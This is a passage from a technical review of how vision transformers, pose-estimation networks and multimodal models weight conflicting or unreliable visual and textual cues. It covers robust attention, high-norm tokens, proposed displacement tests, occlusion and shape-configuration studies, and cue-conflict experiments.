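The redescending penalty helped a lot here, while Huber's penalty did almost nothing. The main results list 98.40% without an attack and 77.39%, 48.11% and 33.40% under attack, but the detailed results show that each figure comes from a different setting. The setting that reached 33.40% lost more than seven points on clean images and needed eight rounds in each attention layer. In a text model, six rounds already took 3.6 times as long as ordinary attention.

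The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy looks better on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. MCP raised accuracy under PGD from 30.2% to 65.6% at 1/255 and from 0.0% to 13.0% at 8/255, while clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.6%. Huber's penalty also raised accuracy at 1/255, to 51.6%, with almost no loss on clean images.

Han and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with robust attention on ImageNet and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at 1/255. The projected version raised accuracy under this attack from 41.84% to 44.51%. Accuracy also rose by 3.4 points under FGSM, and from 72.23% to 73.22% on clean images. On ImageNet-C, whose images have noise, blur and similar damage, the error score fell from 71.14 to 68.34. These gains are much smaller than those of Hou and colleagues, but the models, training and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison.

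It isn't clear why either method should help against these attacks, which spread small changes over the whole image. When every part shifts slightly, there is no unaltered majority to make outliers stand out. Perhaps the network's layers magnify the changes in some tokens more than in others. Hou and colleagues found larger residuals for altered tokens, but in a text model where the attacker had replaced particular words. Or repeated reweighting may make the network's gradients harder for an attacker to follow. If so, a better attack than the short, seven-step one would undo part of the gain. This objection applies less to Han and colleagues' results, because their model also gained 4.3 points against SPSA, an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

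Neither set of experiments corrupted one patch and left the others alone, which is the case that the theory is about.

### Tokens with very large norms

Trained vision transformers produce outlier tokens even without an attacker. In 2024 Timothée Darcet and colleagues described tokens with a norm (length as a vector) far above that of the rest. In their example, DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, they counted a token as high-norm if its norm exceeded 150. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises their findings. These tokens tend to appear where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. They retain less detail about their own patch than ordinary tokens do, which makes the patch harder to reconstruct from them, but they hold more information about the whole image.

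The network seems to use uninformative patches as storage. Darcet and colleagues retrained it with extra blank tokens, called registers, for this purpose, and the high-norm tokens disappeared from the image patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the large norms and edits their activations in an already trained model, with a similar effect.

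How common such tokens are depends on the definition. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several architectures and counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. This makes models with different scales comparable, but it means every model has outliers, even if its norms form one continuous group.

High-norm tokens tend to attract a large share of attention, according to *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026). This can mislead someone who uses attention to measure the weight of a part. Suppose a pose network stores its summary of a car in a high-norm token that began as a patch of empty road. An attention map would mark the road as the most important place in the picture, although the road's appearance gives no information about the car's heading. The headlights could strongly influence the answer but get little attention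 in the final layers, because earlier layers had already copied their evidence into the road token.

A robust layer might also wrongly treat such a token as corrupted. The network rescales tokens before computing their values, so a large norm doesn't guarantee a large value vector. But a token that stores a global summary may well have a value unlike those of ordinary patches, and MCP would then remove it from the average. This could partly explain the lost accuracy on clean images, though nobody appears to have checked.

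### What a second layer can do

A single attention layer can't compare a patch with the consensus, because the consensus doesn't exist until the layer has finished. The next layer can. Take the six parts that indicate 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 40 degrees, and write each as an arrow of length 1. In the first layer a summary token gives them equal attention, and the average points to 14.9 degrees. In the second layer the summary token uses that direction as its query, and each part uses its own arrow as its key. If a perfect match scores 50, the part at 40 degrees gets about 0.2% of the attention and the output points to 10.2 degrees. (The example leaves out the residual connections, which add each layer's output to what the token already held.)

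Two ordinary attention layers have rejected an outlier that one could not, but they can also increase the error. If the part at 40 degrees receives 80% of the attention in the first layer, that layer's average is 34.1 degrees. The second layer then gives that part 92% of the attention, and the output moves to 37.6 degrees.

Racioppo describes depth as repeated estimation. If the readings stayed fixed, each further layer would reweight them again, and the estimate would settle on the cluster nearest to the query, which may not be the largest. Real transformers meet the derivation's conditions only loosely, because every layer has its own learned matrices, the tokens change from layer to layer, and the standard design adds the attention output to a token instead of moving the token towards it. The derivation shows what a deep network could compute, but training might produce that rule, a better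 one or none at all. Training only on clean images of whole objects does little to favour such a rule.

The derivation also leaves out the feedforward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. After attention, a token can contain both its own evidence and an average of the other tokens' evidence. A feedforward layer could compare the two and shrink the token's own evidence when they disagree. The later attention weights might then look even, although the network had already discounted the part.

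## What tests show about pose networks

Giving a pose network the displacement test that Cohen and colleagues gave people would directly show whether it has learned to discount unreliable parts.

### How to run a displacement test on a network

The rod and peg can serve as the test object.

1. Show the network the rod alone and record the orientation it predicts.
2. Add the peg so that it touches the rod, and record how far the prediction turns.
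3. Lift the peg away from the rod in small steps, changing nothing else, and record the turn at each step.
4. Convert each turn into a weight by finding the value at which the principal axis turns equally far.
5. Repeat with many overall angles and many pairs of parts.

The conversion in step 4 uses values like these:

| Peg lifted by | Turn at weight 0.25 | Turn at weight 0.5 | Turn at weight 1 |
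|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 3.8 degrees | 6.6 degrees | 10.7 degrees |
| 2 units | 8.5 degrees | 15.8 degrees | 26.0 degrees |
| 4 units | 15.7 degrees | 31.2 degrees | 46.0 degrees |

The raw turn in a prediction can hide a large discount. Suppose the peg's weight drops from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 as the peg moves out, while the prediction turns by 10.7, 15.8 and 15.7 degrees. Judged by the turns alone, the peg's influence seems to grow and then level off.

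The shape of the weight curve shows what kind of rule the network follows:

- A weight of 1 at every distance means the network averages all the dots equally.
- A weight that starts near 1 and falls to 0 is the redescending pattern, which people showed with dot clusters.
- A weight that falls in inverse proportion to distance resembles Huber's rule, under which a far-off part keeps a limited pull.
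- A constant weight between 0 and 1 means the network counts the peg for less, perhaps because it is small, but not because it disagrees with the rod.

If the weight is 0 even when the peg touches the rod, the network ignores pegs altogether. It would then also miss a small part that shows which end is the front.

Unlike people, networks normally give the same output every time they receive the same image, so an experimenter can work out a weight for each image. These weights would show whether an average of one half comes from a weight of one half on each image or from a mixture of zeros and ones, which the human averages did not show. Ordinary prediction errors cancel out if they affect the images with and without the peg equally. If the remaining shifts have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the average over 100 pairs of images has a standard error of 1 degree.

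Many networks don't output an axis, so the experimenter has to train an extra layer to read one out. If the training shapes have two parts, the layer will learn from their labels how much weight to give the second part. Training only on single-part shapes avoids this, because every weighting rule gives the same axis for them.

For a network that predicts a facing direction, the experimenter can instead turn one part on the spot, such as a pedestrian's head. Let the head turn by $\delta$ and the prediction by $\theta$. If the prediction is the direction of a weighted sum of two arrows, the sine rule gives the ratio of the weights:

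$$\frac{w_{\text{head}}}{w_{\text{body}}}=\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin(\delta-\theta)}$$

A 5-degree turn in the prediction implies a ratio of 0.21 when the head has turned by 30 degrees, but only 0.09 when the head has turned by 90. Under plain averaging, the ratio is the same at every head angle, even though the prediction's turn grows and then shrinks as the head turns further.

### Controls

A peg hanging in mid-air is unlike most training images, and that alone might change the prediction. One good check is to mirror the image so that the peg lies below the rod. If the peg really pulls the predicted axis towards it, the change should reverse. Another is to put the peg beyond the end of the rod, in line with it and with the same gap. The image is then about as unusual as before, but a pull towards the peg would no longer turn the predicted axis.

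Moving the peg also changes the object's outline. Pose networks often receive a crop centred on the box around the object, and lifting the peg by 4 units makes that box 7 units high instead of 3. The rod then sits nearer the bottom edge of the crop, which could affect the prediction. Using the same large crop for every image prevents this.

Reversed predictions, like those Hara and colleagues found with cars, can distort the averages. If 10 of 100 predictions flip by 180 degrees, the average moves by 18 degrees, more than the attached peg's full pull. The experimenter should count reversals separately and score the remaining predictions as usual.

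These controls still don't show why a network discounts the peg. To find out, the experimenter would also have to blur the peg in place or change its material.

Nobody appears to have published a displacement test on a pose network or a vision transformer. The existing evidence is indirect and comes mostly from tests that hide part of an object or require networks to name objects instead of judging their orientation.

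### Tests with hidden parts

Pose researchers often compare accuracy on LINEMOD, where the labelled objects are mostly in full view, with accuracy on Linemod-Occlusion, where other objects partly cover them. A covering object hides evidence of the target's pose, but it also adds its own edges and textures, which might suggest a different pose. A lower score on Linemod-Occlusion combines both effects, so it can't show how much weight the network gave to the covering object.

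Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021) concluded in *NeMo* that standard deep networks do not predict pose robustly when something partly covers the object or when the pose is unlike those in training. They propose a neural mesh model, which combines a simple 3D mesh of the object with a model of the features a network should extract at each point. This render-and-compare method compares features instead of pictures and adjusts the pose by gradient descent. They report that it is highly robust to conditions outside the training data.

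The explicit comparison could explain much of the gain. A mesh shows what each point should look like in a given pose, so a covered point stands out as a mismatch. If each mismatch adds only a limited amount to the total error, as with a redescending penalty, covered points can't dominate the fit. But the reported gains are for covered objects and unfamiliar poses, and those tests differ from one in which a part points the wrong way.

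Orient Anything, the predecessor of the V2 model, is a network that works without a mesh. For each of three angles, it predicts a probability for every degree and picks the most likely value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Orient Anything*, trained it on two million rendered images, each showing one complete object, and tried cropping these images at random to imitate occlusion. They tested it on 1,600 photographs, 20 for each of 80 kinds of object, and had it choose which of eight horizontal directions the object faced. Cropping raised its accuracy from 69.85% to 70.19%. They call this improvement significant, but it amounts to at most about five photographs and could easily be chance. The test didn't separate photographs with covered objects from the rest, so the average could understate the benefit for those.

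Another comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closer to testing misleading evidence. Accuracy was 69.85% when they cut the object out with a segmentation mask and 67.49% when they gave the model everything inside the object's bounding box. The box can contain background and pieces of other objects, so the model evidently doesn't ignore them completely. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training on isolated objects, which left the model unfamiliar with any background. Another possible explanation is that neighbouring objects pulled the predictions towards their own orientations. Checking whether the errors point towards the neighbour's orientation would help to decide between the two explanations.

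Wang and colleagues trained Orient Anything V2 on 600,000 synthetic objects and a set of labelled photographs, blanking out random patches to imitate occlusion. They don't report how much the blanking helped, and they acknowledge that predictions are less accurate when occlusion is severe or the view contains very little information. Blanking a patch teaches the network to manage without it, but not to reject a patch that indicates the wrong orientation, because the remaining patches still come from the same object in the same pose.

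V2 can also estimate how far an object has turned between two pictures. This tests how it handles missing evidence, because a large turn hides many parts that were visible before. The next table gives the median errors for V2 and for POPE, a method that matches points between the pictures.

| Pairs of pictures | Image set | V2 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turn of 15 degrees | LINEMOD | 7.8 degrees | 15.7 degrees |
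| Average turn of 15 degrees | YCB-Video | 6.1 degrees | 13.9 degrees |
| Average turn of 78 degrees | LINEMOD | 28.8 degrees | 98.0 degrees |
| Average turn of 78 degrees | YCB-Video | 15.8 degrees | 41.9 degrees |

On the pairs with small turns, always answering "no turn" would give an average error of about 15 degrees, so POPE's scores there are hardly better than no estimate. V2 is clearly better than POPE on the large turns. Its designers attribute this to learning from an object's overall appearance instead of matching details, which become scarce when the two pictures share little visible surface. The result shows that V2 needs less overlap between the pictures than POPE does, but the test included no misleading evidence.

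Tests with noise or bad weather don't show whether a network weights parts by reliability. OOD-CV, a benchmark of unusual photographs, sorts its images by what is unusual, such as the weather, the setting, or the object's shape, pose or texture. Fog over a whole car makes all its parts less reliable, but they still indicate the same orientation. To test the weighting, an experimenter would have to blur only one part and then move it.

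### Why surviving occlusion doesn't prove discounting

An estimator can cope well with hidden parts, which supply no evidence, but badly with misleading parts, which supply wrong evidence, or the reverse. Suppose each of ten parts indicates an object's angle with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 6 degrees. The estimator takes either the mean or the median of the angles from the visible parts.

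| Estimator | Standard deviation, all ten visible | Standard deviation, five hidden | Average shift when two of the ten are 60 degrees off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.9 degrees | 2.7 degrees | 12 degrees |
| Median | 2.2 degrees | 3.2 degrees | 1.9 degrees |

The mean doesn't discount any parts, but it is slightly better than the median when half the object is hidden. A comparison using only occluded objects would therefore favor the mean, even though two misleading parts shift it more than six times as far as they shift the median.

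A fair test would cover the same area of the object in three ways: with a flat grey patch, which removes the part; with texture that has no clear direction, which adds clutter; and with the same part copied from a picture where the object faces another way, which adds false evidence. If the copied part moves the prediction towards its own direction but the grey patch doesn't, the network is giving weight to the false evidence. If all three have the same small effect, the network is probably discounting the part. Real occluders fall between these cases, so a single occlusion score is hard to interpret.

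### Local shape and the arrangement of parts

A network can detect that a part is out of place only if it represents how the parts are arranged. Psychologists have tested whether recognition networks do this, with conflicting results. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016, *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*) argued that networks trained to name objects develop a human-like sensitivity to shape. The networks correctly classified about 40% of silhouettes, which have no texture.

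Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. In one experiment, they filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the texture of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and showed them to the network VGG-19. Its top choice matched the shape in 5 cases and the texture in 4. On average, the correct shape label ranked 209th among 1,000 categories. The network gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals.

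Their last experiment, according to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, started from silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. When the researchers scrambled the parts but kept many of the local edges, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. The networks apparently responded to pieces of outline largely regardless of where the pieces were.

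Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, used animal silhouettes to test whether networks are sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, producing what York University calls "Frankensteins". This kept most of the local features but made the configuration wrong. *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (AZoLifeSciences, 2022) reports that changes meant to make the networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to configuration. Elder speculated that networks would need training on tasks beyond naming categories.

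Newer models give different results. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, point out that flipping half a silhouette doesn't change a symmetrical shape, and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs.

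| Network | Training | Pairs correct, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Category labels | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images paired with text | 56 |

The best of the 86 models tested approached human scores. The two ViT-B/16 networks have similar architectures and nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, about 75% and 76%, so the difference in training probably explains most of the gap. Networks that can use only small regions of the image scored close to chance, which suggests that the edges where tiles meet don't reveal the answer.

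Doshi and colleagues also restricted the attention in DINOv2. Performance dropped sharply when each patch in the middle layers could attend only to patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when it could attend only to more distant ones. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on long-range attention. DINOv2 therefore combines evidence from distant parts, as a network would need to do to detect that one part is inconsistent with another. An experimenter could run the displacement test with and without restricting attention to nearby patches. If the discount disappeared under the restriction, that would suggest it came from comparing parts and not from the peg's appearance alone.

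All these experiments tested recognition rather than orientation, and being good at recognition can even make a network worse at judging orientation. A network that names a car equally well from every side needs less information about which side is showing. Hara and colleagues took a recognition network with 33 blocks of layers, kept its weights fixed, and tried to read a car's heading from different depths. The error was smallest at the 22nd block and larger in later ones, so the middle of the network held more usable information about heading than the layers near the output. Baker and colleagues note that a network may similarly represent shape without using it to choose a label. Their experiments therefore can't rule out that training on orientation would make the same network use arrangement.

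A high score on tile puzzles also doesn't guarantee good orientation estimates. When Wang and colleagues built the first Orient Anything, accuracy on real photographs was 69.85% starting from DINOv2, 57.26% starting from MAE, which learned to fill in missing patches, and 49.27% starting from CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, as SigLIP did. CLIP's type of training should have been a better starting point if recognising rearranged tiles mattered most. A network that represents arrangement well may also use a displaced part to revise its judgement of the whole object instead of discounting the part.

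### Orientations missing from training

A displacement test may show a network parts at angles it has never seen, so it matters which new angles networks can handle. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell 50 similar objects apart, such as 50 aeroplanes. The networks saw between 10 and 40 of the objects from every direction and the rest from only a narrow range of directions. They then had to identify the objects in the second group at angles missing from those objects' training images, where guessing would be right 2% of the time.

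The networks scored well above chance when the new view was close to a familiar one, or was a familiar picture rotated in the image plane. For most other rotations, they scored at or below chance. The pattern was similar for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Training them with more of the objects shown from every direction helped, but mainly with in-plane rotations.

To predict which views would work, Cooper and colleagues combined several measures. One takes the axis $\hat e$ around which a familiar view has to turn to produce the new one, and compares it with the camera's line of sight $c$:

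$$E=\max_{\text{familiar views}}\lvert c\cdot\hat e\rvert$$

Both vectors have length 1, so a rotation purely in the image plane scores 1, a rotation about an axis 60 degrees from the line of sight scores 0.5, and one about a perpendicular axis scores 0. The other measures capture how small the rotation is and whether the object's silhouette is similar. Together, the measures correlated above 0.8 with the networks' accuracy across angles in every condition.

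Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, found a smaller difference in the same direction. Most of the recognition networks they tested were slightly more robust to in-plane rotations than to others. Cooper and colleagues suggest that other rotations are harder because the object hides some of its own parts. An in-plane rotation only moves the parts already visible, while a rotation in depth replaces some of them with others.

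Their results on silhouettes also show how recognising an object can conflict with judging its orientation. Networks that had seen certain aeroplanes only from the front could identify them from behind, where the outline is similar. Treating the two views alike helps a network name the aeroplane, but a pose network that did so would be wrong by 180 degrees.

Cooper and colleagues used fairly small networks and classification tasks, so the limits they found may not apply to large pose models. Orient Anything V2 was much more accurate than POPE on turns averaging 78 degrees, with objects it hadn't been trained on. Still, a first displacement test should move and rotate the part only in the image plane. If the part turned in depth, new surfaces would come into view, and the network might give the part less weight simply because it didn't recognise them.

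## How multimodal models weight conflicting cues and read orientation

Orientation benchmarks for multimodal models count correct answers. Other experiments, borrowed from research on human perception, measure how much weight a model gives each of two conflicting cues. Most of these experiments use an image and a sentence as the cues, rather than two parts of one object.

### Orientation scores on DORI

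DORI (Discriminative Orientation Reasoning Intelligence), the multiple-choice benchmark by Tasnim and colleagues, has 33,656 questions about 13,652 images. About a third of the images are real and the rest are simulated. The benchmark has seven tasks, each with coarse and fine questions, and the March 2026 version reports results for 24 models. The best scores were 54.2% on coarse questions and 45.0% on fine ones, compared with about 26% and 17% for guessing.

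The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are some of the scores of Qwen3-32B, one of the best open models in the test:

| Task | Guessing | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Which way an object faces, coarse | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Which way an object faces, fine | 19.8% | 59.2% |
| Rotation about one axis, coarse | 20.7% | 31.6% |
| Rotation about several axes, fine | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| How two objects face relative to each other, coarse | 15.0% | 9.2% |
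| Whether an object is in its usual orientation, coarse | 34.8% | 7.0% |

A score of 7% where guessing gets 35% means the model favours particular wrong answers. Across all models, the largest drops were on rotations about several axes and on comparisons between two objects. The newest models tested, Gemini 3 Flash preview and GPT-5-mini, correctly answered 63% and 60% of the fine questions about one object's facing direction, but only 8% and 10.5% of those comparing two objects, where guessing gets 10%. No DORI scores were found for later frontier models, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

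The 45.0% also needs some caution. It is GPT-4o's score on the fine questions, but the model's listed coarse score is only 19.0%, below chance. The best model on the fine questions should not do so badly on the easier coarse ones, so perhaps one of the two averages is wrong or some answers were misread during scoring.

Tasnim and colleagues also gave 14 experts a sample of 700 questions, and the experts scored up to 92%. Those questions had only three options, so this figure isn't comparable with 54.2%. The best closed model scored roughly 20 points lower than the experts on the same sample.

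### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the weights

DORI doesn't test objects whose parts indicate conflicting orientations. If every part of a car indicates the same heading, a model will give the same answer whether it weights the parts equally, uses robust weighting or ignores half the car.

When the test images contain no stray parts, accuracy can rank a model that follows stray parts above one that discounts them. Suppose a question divides the circle into eight equal sectors. A model that discounts stray parts perfectly, but whose readings have a standard deviation of 40 degrees, chooses the right sector about 41% of the time. A model with a standard deviation of 2 degrees does so about 96% of the time, even if it would follow any stray part completely.

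Many errors also arise after the model has processed the image. A question about several rotations requires tracking the axes and the order of the turns. Wording also matters, since most of the models that Tasnim and colleagues tested without the structured prompts did much worse on at least some tasks. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 27,000 DORI questions, its accuracy on held-out questions rose by 37 to 43 points. Some of that gain may come from learning what the questions mean.

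Models did better on people and animals than on furniture and containers. Tasnim and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on shortcuts such as recognising faces. They may be right, but an estimator that weighted every part by its reliability would also do better on objects with a face, because a face shows clearly which side is the front. Telling these explanations apart requires images in which the face conflicts with another orientation cue.

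### The cue-conflict method

Psychologists have long used such disagreements to measure weights. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks used them to show that people combine sight and touch roughly as inverse-variance weighting prescribes. For a model that estimates a quantity from an image and a sentence, the method has four steps:

1. Give the model each cue alone, many times, and measure the spread of its errors.
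2. From the two spreads, compute the weights that an ideal observer would use.
3. Give the model both cues with a small disagreement, and see where its answer falls between them.
4. Make one cue less reliable and repeat.

The weight of the image is

$$w_{\text{image}}=\frac{\text{answer}-\text{value in the text}}{\text{value in the image}-\text{value in the text}}$$

For example, if the sentence puts a marker at 0.50, the image shows it at 0.60, and the model answers 0.53, the image has a weight of 0.3. The two cues should disagree only slightly, because a large conflict could lead the model to reject one of them altogether, which is a different reason for a low weight.

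Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 with the image alone and 0.04 with the text alone. The ideal image weight is then 0.8, and it falls to 0.2 if blur raises the image-only standard deviation to 0.08. A model whose image weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3 has adjusted in the right direction, but by only half as much as it should, so its weights have a slope of 0.5 when plotted against the ideal weights. The slope doesn't show whether the weights are right on average, so a model can have a slope of 1 and still give the image too little weight every time.

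A displacement test changes how much a part conflicts with the rest of the object, while this method changes how reliable a cue is. The two therefore measure different kinds of discounting.

### Estimating a position from a picture and a sentence

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, applied the method to six multimodal models. The image showed a marker as a blob on a ruled line, at six levels of blur and noise. The sentence gave the marker's position as an interval, at six widths from an exact value to half the length of the line. When the two cues disagreed, they differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

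A sentence such as "between 0.4 and 0.6" gives no reason to prefer the midpoint. If the image indicates 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an observer who treats the interval correctly gives the image a weight of 0.72, while one who replaces the interval with a bell curve of the same spread gives it 0.57. Xie and Alanwar compared the models with both ideal observers.

| Model | Slope, bell-curve ideal | Slope, interval ideal |
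|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models gave the image more weight when it was relatively more reliable, but by the stricter standard they adjusted by only 11 to 82% of the ideal amount. They also gave the image too little weight on average, from 0.01 to 0.49 when the ideal was 0.15 to 0.54. There were exceptions in the other direction, such as Qwen3-VL-32B, which gave the image 0.70 of the weight when the image was clean and the sentence was exact.

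Between 39 and 78% of the individual answers were exactly the midpoint of the interval in the text, so much of the apparent blending is copying. A mean image weight of 0.3 therefore often describes a model that copies the text most of the time and reads the image otherwise. Averages couldn't settle whether people judging dot clusters blended cues or switched between them, but here the copied values are easy to spot.

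When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler from the image, so that the models could barely read the position, five of the six gave the image almost no weight (a mean of 0.00 to 0.07, where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20). The weights also shifted with the wording of the prompt. Four of the six models share a Qwen language component, and the two that don't were the worst at reading the ruler and furthest from the ideal. It is therefore hard to say whether the ranking reflects how well the models weight cues, how well they read the ruler, or which language component they use.

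An earlier benchmark distinguishes more clearly between how well models perform a task and how they weight cues. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had nine models estimate marker positions, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path, and the duration of a conversation. The models received the first three tasks as text, an image or both, and only the images were blurred in some trials. In the line task, many models gave a blurred image less weight.

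GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect on the maze task when it had only the text, and much worse with only the image. With both, it should have almost ignored the image, but it didn't discount it enough. A calculation with invented numbers shows why a benchmark could miss this. Say the text alone gives errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the image alone gives 0.10. The ideal image weight is 1%. If the model uses 20%, its combined error is

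$$\sqrt{(0.8\times0.01)^2+(0.2\times0.10)^2}=0.022$$

This is more than twice the error the model would make by ignoring the image, but it still compares well with most other models' errors.

When given both inputs, Llama-4 Maverick did better than the ideal weighted average of its two separate answers. This is possible because the ideal average is only the best linear combination of those answers, while a model that sees both inputs at once can use one to interpret the other. For example, the text may have helped it find the right line in the picture. Ma and colleagues found that a nonlinear model predicted its answers to the combined inputs better than any weighted average did.

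They also scored whether each model's behaviour changed in the right direction under five conditions, such as blurring the image or giving the model a longer history of earlier trials, which should make it rely more on the range of values it has seen. Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4-multimodal were fairly inaccurate but scored decently on this measure. It counts only the direction of each change, so a tiny adjustment earns as much as one of the correct size. Phi-4-multimodal had the lowest slope in Xie and Alanwar's test, where the size of the adjustment mattered.

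### Choosing between two answers

Many questions about images have no midpoint. If a passage describes the sky as grey and the photo shows it as blue, an answer between the two makes no sense. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, therefore measured preferences as log-odds. For a question $q$, a text $t$ that supports answer $a_T$ and an image $v$ that supports answer $a_V$, the model's joint preference is

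$$s_J=\ln P(a_T\mid q,t,v)-\ln P(a_V\mid q,t,v)$$

A value of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, 1 gives the text's answer a probability of 73%, and a negative value favours the image. They measured the same log-odds under three other conditions. The question alone gives $\pi_0$, the model's preference before it sees any evidence. Adding only the text gives $s_T$, and adding only the image gives $s_V$. The strength of each source is the change it produces by itself, $e_T=s_T-\pi_0$ and $e_V=s_V-\pi_0$. The model they propose for the joint preference is

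$$s_J=\beta_Te_T+\beta_Ve_V+\pi_0$$

If both $\beta$ values are 1, this is Bayes' rule for two independent sources of evidence. Fitted values other than 1 show how much the model under- or overuses each source.

The $\beta$ values don't change with blur, which may seem odd in a model of reliability. Reliability enters through the evidence instead. Suppose a reading $x$ has normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the candidates are $a$ and $b$. The evidence for $a$ over $b$ is

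$$\frac{(x-b)^2-(x-a)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ doubles and $x$ stays the same, the evidence falls to a quarter. Adding log-odds therefore automatically weights each reading by its inverse variance.

Barua and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to about 10 billion parameters on 2,765 conflicts drawn from scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. They crossed six levels of blur with six levels of text noise, which replaced anywhere from none to all of the passage's words with random ones. They fitted the two weights only on conditions where at most one source was degraded, then predicted the models' preferences on new examples in the 25 conditions where both were degraded. The next table compares several rules by $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

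| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The original weights predicted preferences about as well as newly fitted ones when Barua and colleagues changed the kind of damage, blacking out pixels instead of blurring the image and making the passage vaguer instead of scrambling it.

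This explains how a model can follow the text while giving the image more weight. For Qwen3.5-4B on real-world scenes, the fitted weights are 0.477 for text and 0.707 for the image. With clean inputs, the mean evidence is 4.768 from the text and −1.653 from the image, and the mean prior is −0.102. So

$$s_J=0.477\times4.768-0.707\times1.653-0.102=1.00$$

The model gives the text's answer a probability of about 73%, although it weights a unit of evidence from the image almost one and a half times as heavily as a unit from the text. The text has more influence because it supplies nearly three times as much evidence. It states the answer, whereas the model has to work the answer out from the pixels. If blur halves the evidence from the image, $s_J$ rises to 1.59 and the probability of the text's answer rises to 83%, with no change in either weight. On scanned documents, the image gives the same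 model much stronger evidence, and the two weighted contributions almost cancel, at 2.36 and 2.48.

Deng and colleagues had earlier described a "blind faith in text" in such models. On this account, much of the apparent preference arises because the text is stronger evidence than the image, though some models also give text more weight. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives text about 1.4 times the weight of the image on two of the three datasets.

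None of this is robust weighting in the statistical sense. Under the fitted rule, strengthening the misleading text moves the preference further at a constant rate, and the interaction term gives no sign that either source's weight depends on how strongly the other contradicts it. The experiment couldn't have shown much outlier rejection anyway, because with only two cues there is no majority, and disagreement alone can't show which cue to reject.

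The preferences are also averages of token probabilities, which may differ from what a model would write. When the models reasoned first and then chose from a list, their choices agreed with the sign of $s_J$ in 75 to 82% of the cases where they answered consistently. Agreement was higher for strong preferences, so the equation describes the models' tendencies better than it predicts individual replies.

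### Cues that training made unnecessary

A model can give no weight to a perfectly reliable cue if it never needed that cue in training. Xie and Alanwar showed this with OpenVLA-OFT, a multimodal model that controls a simulated robot arm. They kept the scene fixed, replaced the instruction with one for another task possible in that scene, and recorded which task the robot completed.

The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a single scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. The robot followed the new instruction in 97% of these episodes. Each task in LIBERO-Object has its own arrangement of objects, so the layout also identifies the task. Here the robot followed the new instruction in 0 to 1% of episodes and carried out the layout's usual task in nearly all the rest. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made almost no difference.

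Inverse-variance weighting would give two equally reliable cues with independent errors half the weight each, even when the cues agreed. But training only rewards a model for reducing its errors. If the layout identifies the task in every training example, learning to use the instruction can't reduce those errors further. The resulting neglect of the instruction looks like extreme discounting, but it doesn't depend on how reliable the instruction is at test time.

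The outcome also depends on how the model was trained. A second robot model, $\pi_{0.5}$, followed the new instruction in 28% of the LIBERO-Object episodes, carried out the layout's usual task in 30% and completed neither in 42%. It had kept some weight on both cues, which is closer to the textbook rule, but partial weights can be worse than relying on either cue alone when the robot has to choose one task.

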